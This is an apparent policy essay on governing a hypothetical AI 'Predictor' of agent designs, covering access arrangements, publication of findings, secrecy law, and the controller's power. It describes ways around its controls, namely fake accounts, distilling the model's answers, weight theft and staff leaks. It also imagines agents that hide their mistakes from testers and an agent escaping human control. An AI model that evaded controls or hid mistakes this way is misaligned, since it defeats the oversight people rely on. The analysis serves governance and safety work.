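Giving access to safety researchers at all the laboratories would probably speed up safety work the most. They could ask follow-up questions within seconds and apply the answers to agents that their employers were about to release. No participating laboratory would gain much over the others, since they could all ask. But the answers would go directly to rival builders, and the controller would have to trust each company to keep the answers from its product teams. A manager could hand the safety team a list of designs that the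 product team wanted to check. Academics and independent researchers would have no access unless the controller admitted them separately.

A closed institute could keep the Predictor in one building and answer questions that outsiders submit. Its staff would run the queries, decide how much to reveal and keep the single running total of estimated harm that the release check needs. Outsiders couldn't run automated searches. If 20 reviewers each handled 5 questions per working day, the institute would answer 100 a day. A rival that needed 524,000 answers, as in the earlier search through about a million designs, would wait about 21 years.

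The drawback is that an honest team with 1,000 questions would take up the whole institute for two weeks. Laboratories would also have to show their designs to the institute's staff or pay for cryptography to hide them.

The choice between these two arrangements depends on how much the queue slows safety work. In the earlier model, the rival builds a dangerous agent in month 18 if nothing leaks. Suppose giving all laboratories access makes the rival 1.5 times as fast, so it finishes in month 12. Suppose also that the institute's answers make it only 1.05 times as fast, so it finishes in month 17. The institute is the better choice if its queue delays safety work by less than about five months. If giving all laboratories access made the rival only 1.1 times as fast, even a one-month delay would be too long.

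An international body could offer answers to countries that would otherwise try to build or steal a Predictor. In return, members could agree to use the safe designs it finds, or to stop capabilities work during a pause. Only this one of the three arrangements gives rival governments a direct reason to cooperate, although the strength of their promises would depend partly on the law behind them.

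However, the members would have to agree on which questions to allow. A country behind in the race would want more informative answers than the leader would be willing to share. Each member's staff could take answers home, and a country that left would keep whatever it had learned. The body would also need a host country, whose government would probably want a say in who gets access. Mythos 5.1 gives some idea of how this could work. So far it is available only to certain US organisations, and Anthropic is coordinating with the US government to admit more domestic and international partners.

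An international body could also set the rules and have a closed institute run the queries. Fewer people would then have direct access, but changing the rules would probably take longer.

### Getting around the controls

A rival that fails an identity check can pretend to be someone else. According to Anthropic, companies that copy its models often use thousands of fake accounts. A closed institute that deals with a few dozen known organisations would be harder to fool this way, but one of them could still ask questions on a rival's behalf.

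People usually use such accounts for distillation, which means training a new model on the answers. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic reported large-scale attempts to extract Claude's abilities for competing models in authoritarian countries. It responded by sending suspected attempts to a weaker model. It also began keeping all traffic for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. With Fable 5.1, it began blocking a common method of extracting the model's reasoning.

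A rival could use the Predictor's answers to train a narrow copy of it. If 20 approved users each asked 500 questions about agent designs and shared the answers, the rival would have 10,000 training examples. The explanations would probably be the most useful part, just as people distilling Claude want its reasoning as well as its final answers. The copy would be less accurate than the Predictor and might not be honest, but the rival could tolerate this if it tested the most promising designs anyway. The rival could also query the copy without limits or release checks.

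Stealing the Predictor's weights would remove all the controls, because the identity checks, query limits and release check are ordinary code around the network. The same is true of Fable and Mythos, which have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged in June that a highly sophisticated state would have a "significant chance" of getting at Mythos 5's unprotected biological capabilities if it made a determined attempt, for instance by stealing the weights, but the company didn't think such states were making this a priority. OpenAI introduced stricter isolation for Astra and encrypted the saved copies of the model.

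*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND study, describes 38 kinds of attack and five levels of security. The lowest level should stop amateurs, and the highest should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. A Predictor that could pick out the best agent designs would be an obvious target for those states, so it would probably need the highest level. RAND also recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems. That favours a single institute over giving every laboratory or member country its own copy.

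A single institute still has to trust its staff. It could require two people to approve each query and divide related questions among different teams, so that few employees see a whole search. But somebody has to combine the answers to judge whether a design is safe, and a rival could learn a lot by hiring that person, who can remember the conclusion without copying any files.

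## Publishing, sharing privately or withholding the findings

Imagine that the Predictor finds that a common way of training agents makes them hide their mistakes from testers, and that a modified version of the method doesn't. Whoever holds this answer has to decide whom to tell. The main options are:

- publish everything at once: the warning, the modified method and the reasons
- publish everything after a delay
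- tell only certain other laboratories
- publish the modified method but not the reasons
- tell nobody.

### Information hazards

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. *Types of information hazards* lists Bostrom's categories, which differ in how much must be disclosed to create a risk. A data hazard involves specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, while an idea hazard needs only a general idea. An attention hazard comes from pointing out information that people may already know.

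Agent designs can involve all of these. A complete training recipe is a data hazard, and its holder can reduce the risk by leaving out the code and settings. That doesn't help much if the hazard is an idea, such as "agents plan better with this kind of memory", because a competent rival can work out the settings. The warning in the example is an attention hazard, since the training method is already common. Even a paper without technical details could lead rivals to look more closely at the method.

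### Short-run and long-run effects of openness

In *Strategic implications of openness in AI development*, Bostrom (2017) expects more openness to be mostly beneficial for the world as a whole in the short run. The long run is more complicated, partly because whether openness is good may depend on whose welfare counts. People alive today benefit from faster progress only if it comes in their lifetimes, so someone who counts only them might accept more risk to speed it up than someone who gives equal weight to all future generations.

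Bostrom thinks openness about safety measures and about an AI's goals is plausibly good for both groups. Openness about source code, science and possibly capability could narrow the gap between competitors around the time advanced AI arrives. The winner might then be unable to use any safety method that takes time or limits performance. For example, a developer with a six-month lead can spend three extra months making its agent safe and still finish first, but not if its publications have cut the lead to one month.

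Publishing the answer "this design works and is safe" would reveal information about both safety and capability, so Bostrom's distinction between openness about safety and openness about capability doesn't settle whether to publish it.

### When publishing helps defenders more than attackers

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out what determines whether a publication prevents more misuse than it enables. Publishing helps attackers little if they would have got the knowledge anyway or can't use it. The same is true of defenders, whose gain also depends on whether a good defence exists, how many people would look for one, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

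The attackers who gain most have enough skill to use a finding but not enough to discover it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone". The table uses invented numbers to apply the idea to rival builders and one agent design.

| Builder | Chance it can use the design | Chance it wouldn't find it alone | Chance it gains from publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small group | 5% | 99% | 5% |
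| Mid-sized company | 80% | 60% | 48% |
| Leading laboratory | 99% | 10% | 10% |

The zone extends to stronger laboratories when almost nobody could have had the insight. If nobody could have found the design without a Predictor, the leading laboratory's chance of gaining would rise from 10% to nearly 99%. People would build a Predictor largely to get answers they can't find on their own, so publishing those answers could help even the strongest rivals.

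Publishing often works well for software flaws because programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Attackers are also fairly likely to find the flaw on their own. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI researchers borrowed their case for openness from computer security, and that the case fits AI less well because AI misuse often exploits social habits instead of code. Criminals have used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the phone, and nobody can write a patch that stops people from trusting familiar voices. Software might detect the fake, but using it could mean monitoring ordinary calls. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will increase harm from misuse in a significant fraction of cases.

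Their main argument is about deliberate misuse, whereas a rival builder may not want to harm anyone. In an appendix, they suggest that the framework also works for careless users, except that researchers can then fix the technology itself, perhaps before publishing. For agents, the fix would be a safer design, but each company would have to choose to retrain its agents and might lose performance. That makes a flaw in an agent design more like the flaw in master-key locks, another of their examples, than like a software flaw. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system.

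### GPT-2 and delayed publication

In February 2019 OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 but delayed releasing the weights of the larger versions, because it worried that people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news. Two master's students at Brown University then built and published their own version, to show that a malicious actor could easily do the same. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised the delay, arguing that such models weren't dangerous. When his own team published one, he accepted that there were dangers but argued that researchers needed access to guard against them.

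OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2 in November 2019 and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That doesn't show whether the delay was worthwhile, because OpenAI would probably have seen much the same thing whether the model was harmless or the release was well managed.

OpenAI withheld the finished model but published the ideas behind it. As Shevlane and Dafoe point out, far more people can rebuild a model from a paper than could have come up with the idea themselves. Someone worried about spillover might need to release the model and withhold the ideas, since a rival with plenty of chips can train its own model once it knows what to build.

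### MIRI and silence

As MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares announced a much stricter policy in its *2018 Update* (2018). Most results would stay inside the organisation unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit for safety. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called this the most extreme reaction yet in a field where researchers routinely post their papers online.

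Soares argued that it is hard to predict whether a better theory of safe AI would also advance capabilities. The theory might be like interval arithmetic, which tracks rounding errors but doesn't make computers faster, or like probability theory, which people can largely ignore when they build an image classifier but which was central to the discovery of machine learning. MIRI's researchers reported that they thought more freely in closed meetings because they no longer avoided ideas that might be dangerous.

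He expected substantial drawbacks, including less outside feedback and more difficulty hiring and raising money, but still thought the policy would speed up research overall. Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), he wrote that the private project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He didn't know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flawed theory. Some staff left.

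Secrecy may not have caused the failure, since ambitious research often fails in public too. But if the theory was flawed, outside critics might have noticed sooner. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* says that in some research areas nobody really knows what MIRI tried or why it didn't work, so others could waste time on the same ideas. A Predictor's mistakes would be similarly hard to catch if only the controller's staff saw its answers.

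### How long a secret lasts

Someone else may find the same design. If one rival has a 5% chance of finding it each month, the chance that it is still secret falls below half after 14 months. With five such rivals searching independently, it falls below half after 3 months. A rival that finds the design on its own won't have the Predictor's warning about it. The holder could therefore prepare the safety findings in advance and publish them as soon as a rival has the design, when publishing would reveal much less about it.

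When researchers expect another group to publish the same result soon, Shevlane and Dafoe recommend asking which decision the whole field should make in such cases. Researchers sometimes argue instead that publishing does no harm because the result will come out anyway, but every group could use this excuse.

Staff also move between companies. If 20 people know an answer and each has a 15% chance of leaving in a given year, there is a 96% chance that at least one leaves that year. A former employee who keeps the answer secret may still steer her new team away from methods she knows will fail.

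Delaying publication works best when a finding loses its value to rivals sooner than its value for safety. If newer ideas have replaced it by the time it comes out, rivals gain little from it, while the safety lesson may still apply to later agents. But if rivals can combine the finding with those newer ideas, the delay only postpones their gain.

### Private sharing and competition law

Sharing findings with a few other laboratories brings in some outside criticism without making the findings public. Three of the biggest companies had been discussing safety for several weeks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*, which relays a Bloomberg report from September 2026. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* adds that they were working on an industry standards body.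 Handing over training methods would go well beyond such talks, especially when a method also improves the product.

Competition law is another obstacle. The US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade, which can include an agreement between competitors to slow development. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to be a problem. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* compares this with sharing model vulnerabilities, incident reports and defensive techniques. Discussions of capabilities, release dates or the pace of development are legally riskier.

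Warning competitors that a method makes agents hide their mistakes is similar to reporting a cyber threat. Telling them that a design works and is safe is legally riskier because it could influence what they build. The riskiest step might be for all the laboratories to promise not to use a dangerous design until someone fixes it, because that could look like an agreement to restrict output. Without such a promise, though, a laboratory that shares a warning has to trust its competitors not to exploit what the warning reveals.

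Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government for a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law for certain safety conversations. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson was suspicious of companies that wanted both new regulations and an exemption (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). OpenAI didn't think its safety talks needed a waiver. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules under such a waiver. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports an attempt to create an exemption through Congress.

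Companies also have little official guidance. *The “Safety” Cartel*, a newsletter article from 2026, reports that the US authorities withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not yet replaced them. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance, such as letters giving the Justice Department's view of a specific plan.

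Official guidance wouldn't prevent private lawsuits. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) mentions a new lawsuit over alleged coordination between leading AI developers to slow progress. US law gives joint research some protection, but Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes it as only partial. A controller that doesn't sell agents would probably be safer, because it could warn each laboratory separately without being its competitor. The laboratories could still face legal trouble if they used the controller as a go-between to coordinate their plans.

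### Which answers suit which option

| Answer | Suggested option |
|---|---|
| No superintelligent agent can be assuredly safe | Publish at once |
| A common safety test misses agents that hide their goals | Tell the test's users, then publish after a delay |
| A widely used method fails dangerously | Publish at once, with a fix if there is one |
| A rarely used method fails dangerously | Warn its users privately |
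| This design works and is safe, and its limits are hard to remove | Publish the design without the reasons |
| This design works and is safe, but its limits are easy to remove | Share it privately with builders likely to keep the limits |
| This is why the design is so capable | Tell nobody outside |

A general impossibility result gives rivals no design to copy, and it is useful only if every builder hears about it. If a test is faulty, the laboratories that rely on it need time to replace it before everyone learns how to pass it. Details of the replacement may have to stay private for longer, because careless builders could train their agents to pass the new test too. "Defending Against Neural Fake News" reports a similar effect with Grover, a model that writes fake news. When its articles were filtered with a detector, the ones that got through were harder to detect.

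A warning about a dangerous method protects only people who hear it, but it may also show them that the method is capable. Whether a public warning reduces use therefore depends on how many builders already use the method. Suppose there are 50 builders, and a public warning persuades 75% of users to drop the method but makes 20% of the others adopt it. The warning would cut the number of users from 40 to 12, but would raise it from 2 to about 10. With these invented rates, a public warning reduces use only if at least 11 of the 50 builders already use the method. For a rare method, a private warning to current users avoids attracting new ones, provided the controller can find out who the current users are.

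Publishing a fix with the warning should persuade more users to switch. Shevlane and Dafoe similarly suggest that researchers put extra work into defensive tools and release those more widely than the rest of their findings.

When a design is safe, the holder wants other builders to copy it unchanged. Builders can do that without knowing why the design works, but they would need to know why to improve it or to remove its limits without breaking it. Leaving out the explanation therefore mostly slows the people the holder is worried about. A rival with enough chips could still work out much of it by removing one part of the design at a time and testing the result.

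The controller would do best to withhold explanations of why a design is so capable, as long as other builders can make their agents safe without them. If safety researchers need such an explanation, the controller could let a few of them read it on site, although each additional reader makes a leak more likely.

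## Secrecy law and its precedents

A law might stop other people from finding and publishing an answer that the Predictor's controller keeps secret, which the controller can't do by staying silent. The United States treats nuclear weapon designs as secret from the moment anyone produces them. A government worried about spillover could try to treat the Predictor's answers about agent designs the same way.

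### Information that is born secret

US officials normally have to classify information before it becomes secret. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, however, "Restricted Data" is "born secret" and stays secret until the government declassifies it, whoever produced it. The term covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of materials such as plutonium, and the use of those materials for energy. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, describe how John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed an atomic bomb on paper in 1976 using only public information, and how the government then classified his work.

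People who pass on Restricted Data can go to prison if they intend to injure the United States or have reason to believe that someone will use the data to do so. The government can also ask a court to stop them in advance.

The Atomic Energy Act doesn't cover agent designs, but if Congress passed a similar law that did, the Predictor itself might be secret as well as its answers. Zhang and Henderson argue that an open model's weights might be born secret if people can retrieve nuclear secrets from them, while for a closed model with good filters, only the outputs might be. A Predictor that can judge agent designs has learned a great deal about why agents work, so a broad law could make its weights secret before anyone asked it about a design.

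If the government owned the Predictor, it could classify the answers without a new law. A 2009 executive order lets officials classify scientific and technical information that the government produces or controls if releasing it could damage national security. They could instruct staff in advance to treat every answer on certain subjects as classified. But in *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) find no existing authority to classify private research and expect courts to require a new act of Congress.

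### The hydrogen bomb article

The best-known test of the born-secret rule began in February 1979, when the freelance writer Howard Morland finished an article for the Wisconsin magazine *The Progressive* on how a hydrogen bomb works. He had put it together from public sources and interviews. The managing editor sent a copy to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy. Officials replied that much of it was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

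Judge Robert Warren temporarily blocked publication on 9 March and issued a preliminary injunction later that month. To his knowledge, no US court had ever stopped a publication in this way. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Warren conceded that the article probably wasn't a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industrial base and many skilled people. But he thought it could help a medium-sized country "by-pass blind alleys". He gave the example of French physicists in the late 1930s who left a simple step out of their equation for a nuclear chain reaction, which nobody noticed for about a year.

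This is very close to the spillover worry. In the earlier example with 1,000 designs, the list of unsafe ones helped a careless rival in the same way, although it didn't explain how to build anything. Warren also accepted that some facts in the article were already public, but found that the article combined them with concepts that weren't. A series of answers from the Predictor could also combine public facts with concepts that aren't public.

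The injunction restricted conversation as well as publication. Erwin Knoll, the magazine's editor, told Minnesota Public Radio (1979) that he couldn't discuss the article's specific contents or give clues to them by confirming or denying what other people had published. A similar restriction would cover most of the Predictor's answers, since an answer to a design query usually confirms or denies somebody else's idea. A researcher who had asked about a design from a public paper couldn't tell a colleague whether the design was any good.

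In September 1979, while the case was on appeal, another Wisconsin newspaper published a letter containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case before a final ruling, and *The Progressive* printed the article in November. Mark and Scher point out that the decision doesn't bind other courts and that the Supreme Court has never ruled on the born-secret rule.

The court order kept the article out of print for about six months. A delay of that length could matter, because in the earlier model of the race, safety researchers with a Predictor finished only six months ahead of the rival.

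### Secret patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also applies to privately owned ideas, but only once someone applies for a patent. If officials decide that disclosure would be "detrimental to national security", the government withholds the patent and forbids the inventor to reveal the invention. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*, the mildest secrecy orders prohibit only export, while the strictest prohibit all disclosure and require secure storage.

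Most secrecy orders stay in force year after year. The Federation of American Scientists counted 5,680 in force in 2016, and there were 6,471 at the end of fiscal 2024. In fiscal 2017, officials issued 132 new orders, 39 of them to private inventors, and cancelled 28 (Federation of American Scientists, 2017).

IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) gives a much lower figure of about 50 new orders a year out of 600,000 applications. That is hard to reconcile with the totals. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) counted 5,792 orders at the end of fiscal 2018, so the total rose by an average of 113 a year over the next six years, even after cancellations. By either count, the orders affect far less than 0.1% of applications.

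The government hasn't published its current criteria for patent secrecy orders, so a company can't be sure whether an agent design would qualify for one. The company can avoid the question by keeping the design as a trade secret instead of applying for a patent. US patents also require a human inventor, which a design proposed by one program and scored by another may not have.

### The dispute over cryptography

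The National Security Agency (NSA) dominated American research on codes until the 1970s, when academics began publishing their own work. In 1977, an NSA employee warned the engineering society IEEE that its members might break arms-export rules by presenting cryptography papers at international meetings. In 1978, the government placed secrecy orders on two encryption devices, one of them from a university, and withdrew both after protests. Researchers and the NSA later agreed on a voluntary system in which authors could submit papers for review before publication.

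The dispute moved to software in the 1990s, when the government classed strong encryption as a munition under its export rules. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, sued because he needed a licence to publish his encryption program, Snuffle. A district court ruled that its source code was speech. A panel of appeal judges largely agreed in 1999, but the government relaxed the export rules before the courts reached a final decision. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that courts should also consider what the code does.

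Mark and Scher conclude from these cases that US courts would probably protect training algorithms, which people read and discuss, but not model weights, which only instruct a machine. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system for them should include free-speech protections.

An answer such as "design D would complete this task, with probability 0.69" looks much more like Bernstein's work than like weights, because it is an ordinary sentence that a researcher might put in a paper. It probably wouldn't be easier to censor because a machine produced it, since Mark and Scher expect courts to treat text that people produce with AI as human speech, even though the AI has no speech rights.

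The government lost control of cryptography partly because mathematicians all over the world could do the work without special materials. Banks and businesses also needed strong encryption, so its spread had large benefits for security. Agent designs can spread just as easily, but their spread is less clearly beneficial.

### Open research and the bird flu papers

During the Cold War, American officials worried that the Soviet Union was learning too much from US universities. President Reagan set the policy in 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189. It provides that federally funded fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and that if national security requires control, the government should classify the research. Fundamental research here means basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish, not proprietary research or industrial development.

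A university team that used a federal grant to study why agents hide their goals would probably qualify, while a company choosing the design of its next product wouldn't. The directive also leaves federal agencies little room to restrict who may see unclassified research. A private controller could still offer tiers of access like those described earlier.

The bird flu controversy showed how hard that middle category is to create. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States altered the H5N1 virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. A US biosecurity advisory board recommended publishing the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. Scientists with a good reason to see those details would receive them privately, but officials had no practical system for deciding who qualified and sending them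 the full papers.

The board changed its advice in March 2012, after seeing revised papers and hearing new evidence about the risks and benefits. It voted unanimously in favour of publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 in favour of publishing Fouchier's, and both had appeared in full by June. The Dutch government had made Fouchier apply for an export licence before he could submit his revised paper to a US journal.

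These reviewers saw the papers only after the experiments were finished and other scientists had read them. The Predictor's controller could review an answer before any person saw it. But a 12–6 vote among experts who had the papers and months to discuss them suggests that many decisions about design answers would also be close.

### Forty thousand toxic molecules

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes a case in which a machine produced dangerous information faster than people could review it. The US company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals had a program that proposed new drug molecules and scored them with models of their likely effects. It rewarded molecules that might treat a disease and penalised those that seemed toxic. For a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons, the researchers changed the scoring to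 reward toxicity instead.

In under six hours, the model produced about 40,000 molecules that met the threshold. These included the nerve agent VX and other known chemical weapons, as well as new molecules that the model predicted would be more toxic. Nobody made the new molecules, so those predictions may be wrong.

The researchers published the experiment without the list of structures. They noted that they could delete the molecules but not the knowledge of how to regenerate them. Their most dangerous finding may therefore have been the idea of reversing the score, which was also what they most wanted to warn people about.

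The Predictor has the same weakness, because a search for designs that are very likely to stay within their limits needs only a small change to become a search for capability. However, a toxic molecule still has to be made, which requires ingredients, equipment and skill. Some agent designs are little more than computer code, so there may be no comparable step between having the answer and using it.

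### Export controls on AI models

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the first US rule controlling exports of model weights. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, except those whose weights anyone could download. In May, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that the control on weights was still unenforced in June 2026.

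By then the government had used export law in a more improvised way. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon had reported a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to Mondaq's *License To Model*. It couldn't check users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. On 30 June, Anthropic announced that the government had lifted the controls, according to CNN's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models* (Gold, 2026).

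Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, asks whether Anthropic was exporting the weights, the act of computing an answer, or the capability itself. Reddie explains that people abroad use such models over the internet while the weights stay in the United States. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can also count as an export.

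Export law would cover a written design answer more easily than it covers access to a model, because the rules have long applied to technical information. The government would first have to add agent designs to its list of controlled technologies. Even then, the rules generally exempt published information and fundamental research. A company might therefore need a licence to email an answer to one foreign colleague but not to post it on a public website, even though publication usually causes more spillover.

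*Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) argues that the June order was hard to sustain while people could get comparable capabilities elsewhere. That may partly explain why the government lifted the order. But it did so after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards, so it may simply have got what it wanted.

### Do the precedents fit agent designs?

Secrecy is easier to maintain when few people can use the information, when using it requires something physical that the state can control, and when everyone can tell which information is secret. The table gives a rough judgement for each case.

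| Information | Few possible users? | Physical choke point? | Clear boundary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb designs | Yes, mostly states | Plutonium, enriched uranium and heavy industry | Mostly |
| Encryption methods | No | None | Clearer for software than for mathematics |
| Altered H5N1 | Specialist laboratories | Virus samples and secure facilities | Fairly clear |
| Toxic molecules | No | Ingredients and equipment | Clear for a list of structures |
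| Frontier model weights | A few companies | Large numbers of chips | Clear with a computing threshold |
| Designs for training a frontier agent | Several companies and states | Large numbers of chips | Unclear |
| Designs that connect existing models | No | Almost none | Unclear |

Designs for frontier training come closest to the nuclear case because a rival needs a lot of chips to use them. Designs that add tools or memory to an existing model are more like encryption, because if one leaked, there would be few physical ways to stop others from using it.

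The scope of a secrecy law would be hard to define. A law covering "all data concerning the design, training or use of capable agents", modelled on the definition in nuclear secrecy law, would cover much of the software industry. A computing threshold would be clearer but would miss designs that only reorganise existing models.

Lawmakers could instead define the secret by its source and cover any answer about agent design from a Predictor above a certain size. The people who run and query the system would then know what the rule covered. But the law wouldn't apply to a rival who found the same design independently, which is the case the born-secret rule was meant to cover. An employee who took an answer to a new job could also present it as her own idea.

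A US secrecy statute might not bind LawZero, which is in Canada. Other governments may also want secrecy. Business Standard's *AI export curbs blur the line between security and mercantilism* cites reports that China's commerce ministry had talked with Chinese technology companies about banning exports of the country's best models. If several countries ran Predictors under separate secrecy laws, each could hide its findings from the others' safety researchers while its own developers used them.

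### The case for classification

Supporters of classification can use Warren's argument that the risks are unequal. A court that wrongly blocks a paper can lift its order later, but nobody can undo the damage if publication helps someone build an agent that escapes human control. Delay also has value even if the secret eventually comes out.

A law would also bind people whom a controller can't reach, such as former employees and competing laboratories. Without such a law, a less careful group may publish a dangerous design that a careful controller has withheld.

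A born-secret rule has the technical advantage that classification reveals nothing about any particular design, because every answer on a subject is secret from the start. If officials read the answers first and classified only the favourable ones, the classification would reveal which answers were favourable, as a selective refusal would. The government had a similar problem when it sued *The Progressive*, because the suit confirmed that the article contained real secrets.

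The nuclear rules also became less strict over time. Congress revised them in 1954 to let industry use more of the research, and the government has gradually declassified a good deal since. A law on design answers could make each answer public after a set period unless officials renewed the restriction. Two or three years would suit a field in which most capability ideas soon lose their value.

### The case against

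In the United States, the biggest legal obstacle to secrecy is freedom of speech. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat the classification of AI research as a prior restraint, meaning a government ban on speech before it happens. The government would have to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. In 1979 it could point to the known effects of hydrogen bombs. In 2025, Mark and Scher thought nobody had demonstrated comparable destruction by AI. The cyber attacks by AI agents in 2026 have strengthened the government's case somewhat, but it would still have to connect a future catastrophe to one particular answer about an agent design.

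Enforcement is also awkward because a trial over leaked secrets can reveal more of them. Mark and Scher report that officials often handle leaks without a trial for this reason. Writing the rules could also take too long. By their account, the usual process can involve up to 90 days of review, 30 to 60 days of public comment and another 90 days of review, which adds up to seven or eight months. Ordinary progress could overtake many leaked ideas in that time. Congress could exempt the agency from these steps, but that would reduce public scrutiny.

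The harm to safety research might be worse than the legal difficulties. After the first Atomic Energy Act in 1946, researchers often couldn't tell what they were allowed to publish. Cliffipedia's *Born secret*, a copy of the Wikipedia article, quotes a complaint about "the intolerable fear that publication of every research finding is a violation". Claude Fable's hidden limits made safety researchers hesitant, and the possibility of prison would presumably make them more so.

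A born-secret rule would also hide the many harmless answers, including those safety researchers could use to decide which approaches to abandon. Foreign colleagues might lose access completely, as Anthropic's foreign staff did in June 2026.

Classification can also lead to state capture, in which a few companies or officials use public rules for their own benefit. The US government's new system for reviewing frontier models has already raised this concern. An executive order from June 2026 asks developers to let officials examine their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release. The White House has kept the review framework secret but discussed it with OpenAI and Anthropic. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that this secrecy favours the large companies that have seen the framework, since the preview largely left out open-source developers.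 A secrecy law for the Predictor could create a bigger advantage if the same companies helped decide which designs were too dangerous for others to know about.

Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* partly defends the secrecy, on the grounds that early access gives the government a head start on cyber threats and that it has good reason to keep what it learns private. This justifies hiding the findings, but not the rules. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that the thresholds in export rules, such as key lengths for encryption, have long been public, while officials kept their methods of assessment classified. A law on design answers could likewise make the list of restricted question types public and keep only the answers secret.

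A licence to operate the Predictor would probably be easier to defend in court than a ban on discussing its answers. Mark and Scher think courts could accept licensing of AI models if the rules set clear standards, require prompt decisions, allow appeals to a judge and make the government justify each refusal. The licence could require identity checks, strong security and a review of every answer before its release. It wouldn't stop a researcher from publishing an answer she had lawfully received, so it would work best if the operator decided whether to release each answer before she saw it.

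## The advantage of whoever controls the Predictor

Release checks, short answers, access rules and secrecy laws limit spillover by keeping the knowledge to fewer people. The better these measures work, the more the controller knows that others don't. Even a well-meaning controller gets this advantage, because its staff can't forget what they learned from the Predictor.

### How control becomes an advantage

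Ordinary code around the Predictor enforces the rules about who may ask what, and the controller runs that code. The controller can therefore ask the questions it denies to others, such as which training steps would produce a capable agent.

The controller can also decide what counts as harm. A company could define it as "a competitor builds a dangerous agent". The release check would then block answers meant for competitors and release the same answers to the company's own engineers. A controller can influence the Predictor less visibly by choosing its training data. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that engineers would decide which sources count as verified, one database at a time. If they listed a ministry's statistics as verified facts, the Predictor could treat figures that the ministry had made up as true.

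Whoever controls the Predictor also has the advantage of seeing what others ask. Suppose five laboratories each submit 200 designs, and the best of the 1,000 is equally likely to come from any of them. Each laboratory has a 20% chance of having submitted the best design. The controller has seen all 1,000 and the Predictor's answers about them, so it can identify the best one. Encrypted submissions would prevent this, but they are expensive and make it harder to enforce the rules on questions.

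The controller can also act on an answer before anyone else hears it. AI companies already use their models internally for months before releasing them. For example, Anthropic developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet between January and March 2024 and released it in June.

### Commercial, military and domestic power

A company that controlled the Predictor could sell better agents sooner than its competitors. This kind of lead is probably the easiest to reverse, since competitors can copy a product once it is on sale and courts can act against a monopoly. The lead could still last if the company spent its profits on more chips and kept using the Predictor to improve its agents.

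A government could use the Predictor to choose agents that control drones or find weaknesses in foreign computer networks. The resulting military lead could be dangerous even if that government never attacked anyone, because other governments wouldn't know what it was asking. They might assume the worst and try to steal or sabotage the Predictor.

A president who wants to ignore parliament and the courts needs an advantage over them, and it doesn't matter much whether foreign governments have the same technology. Keeping the Predictor's answers from foreign rivals does nothing to reduce that advantage, and could increase it if national security becomes the reason for keeping the answers from legislators and judges too.

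### How a small group could use AI to take power

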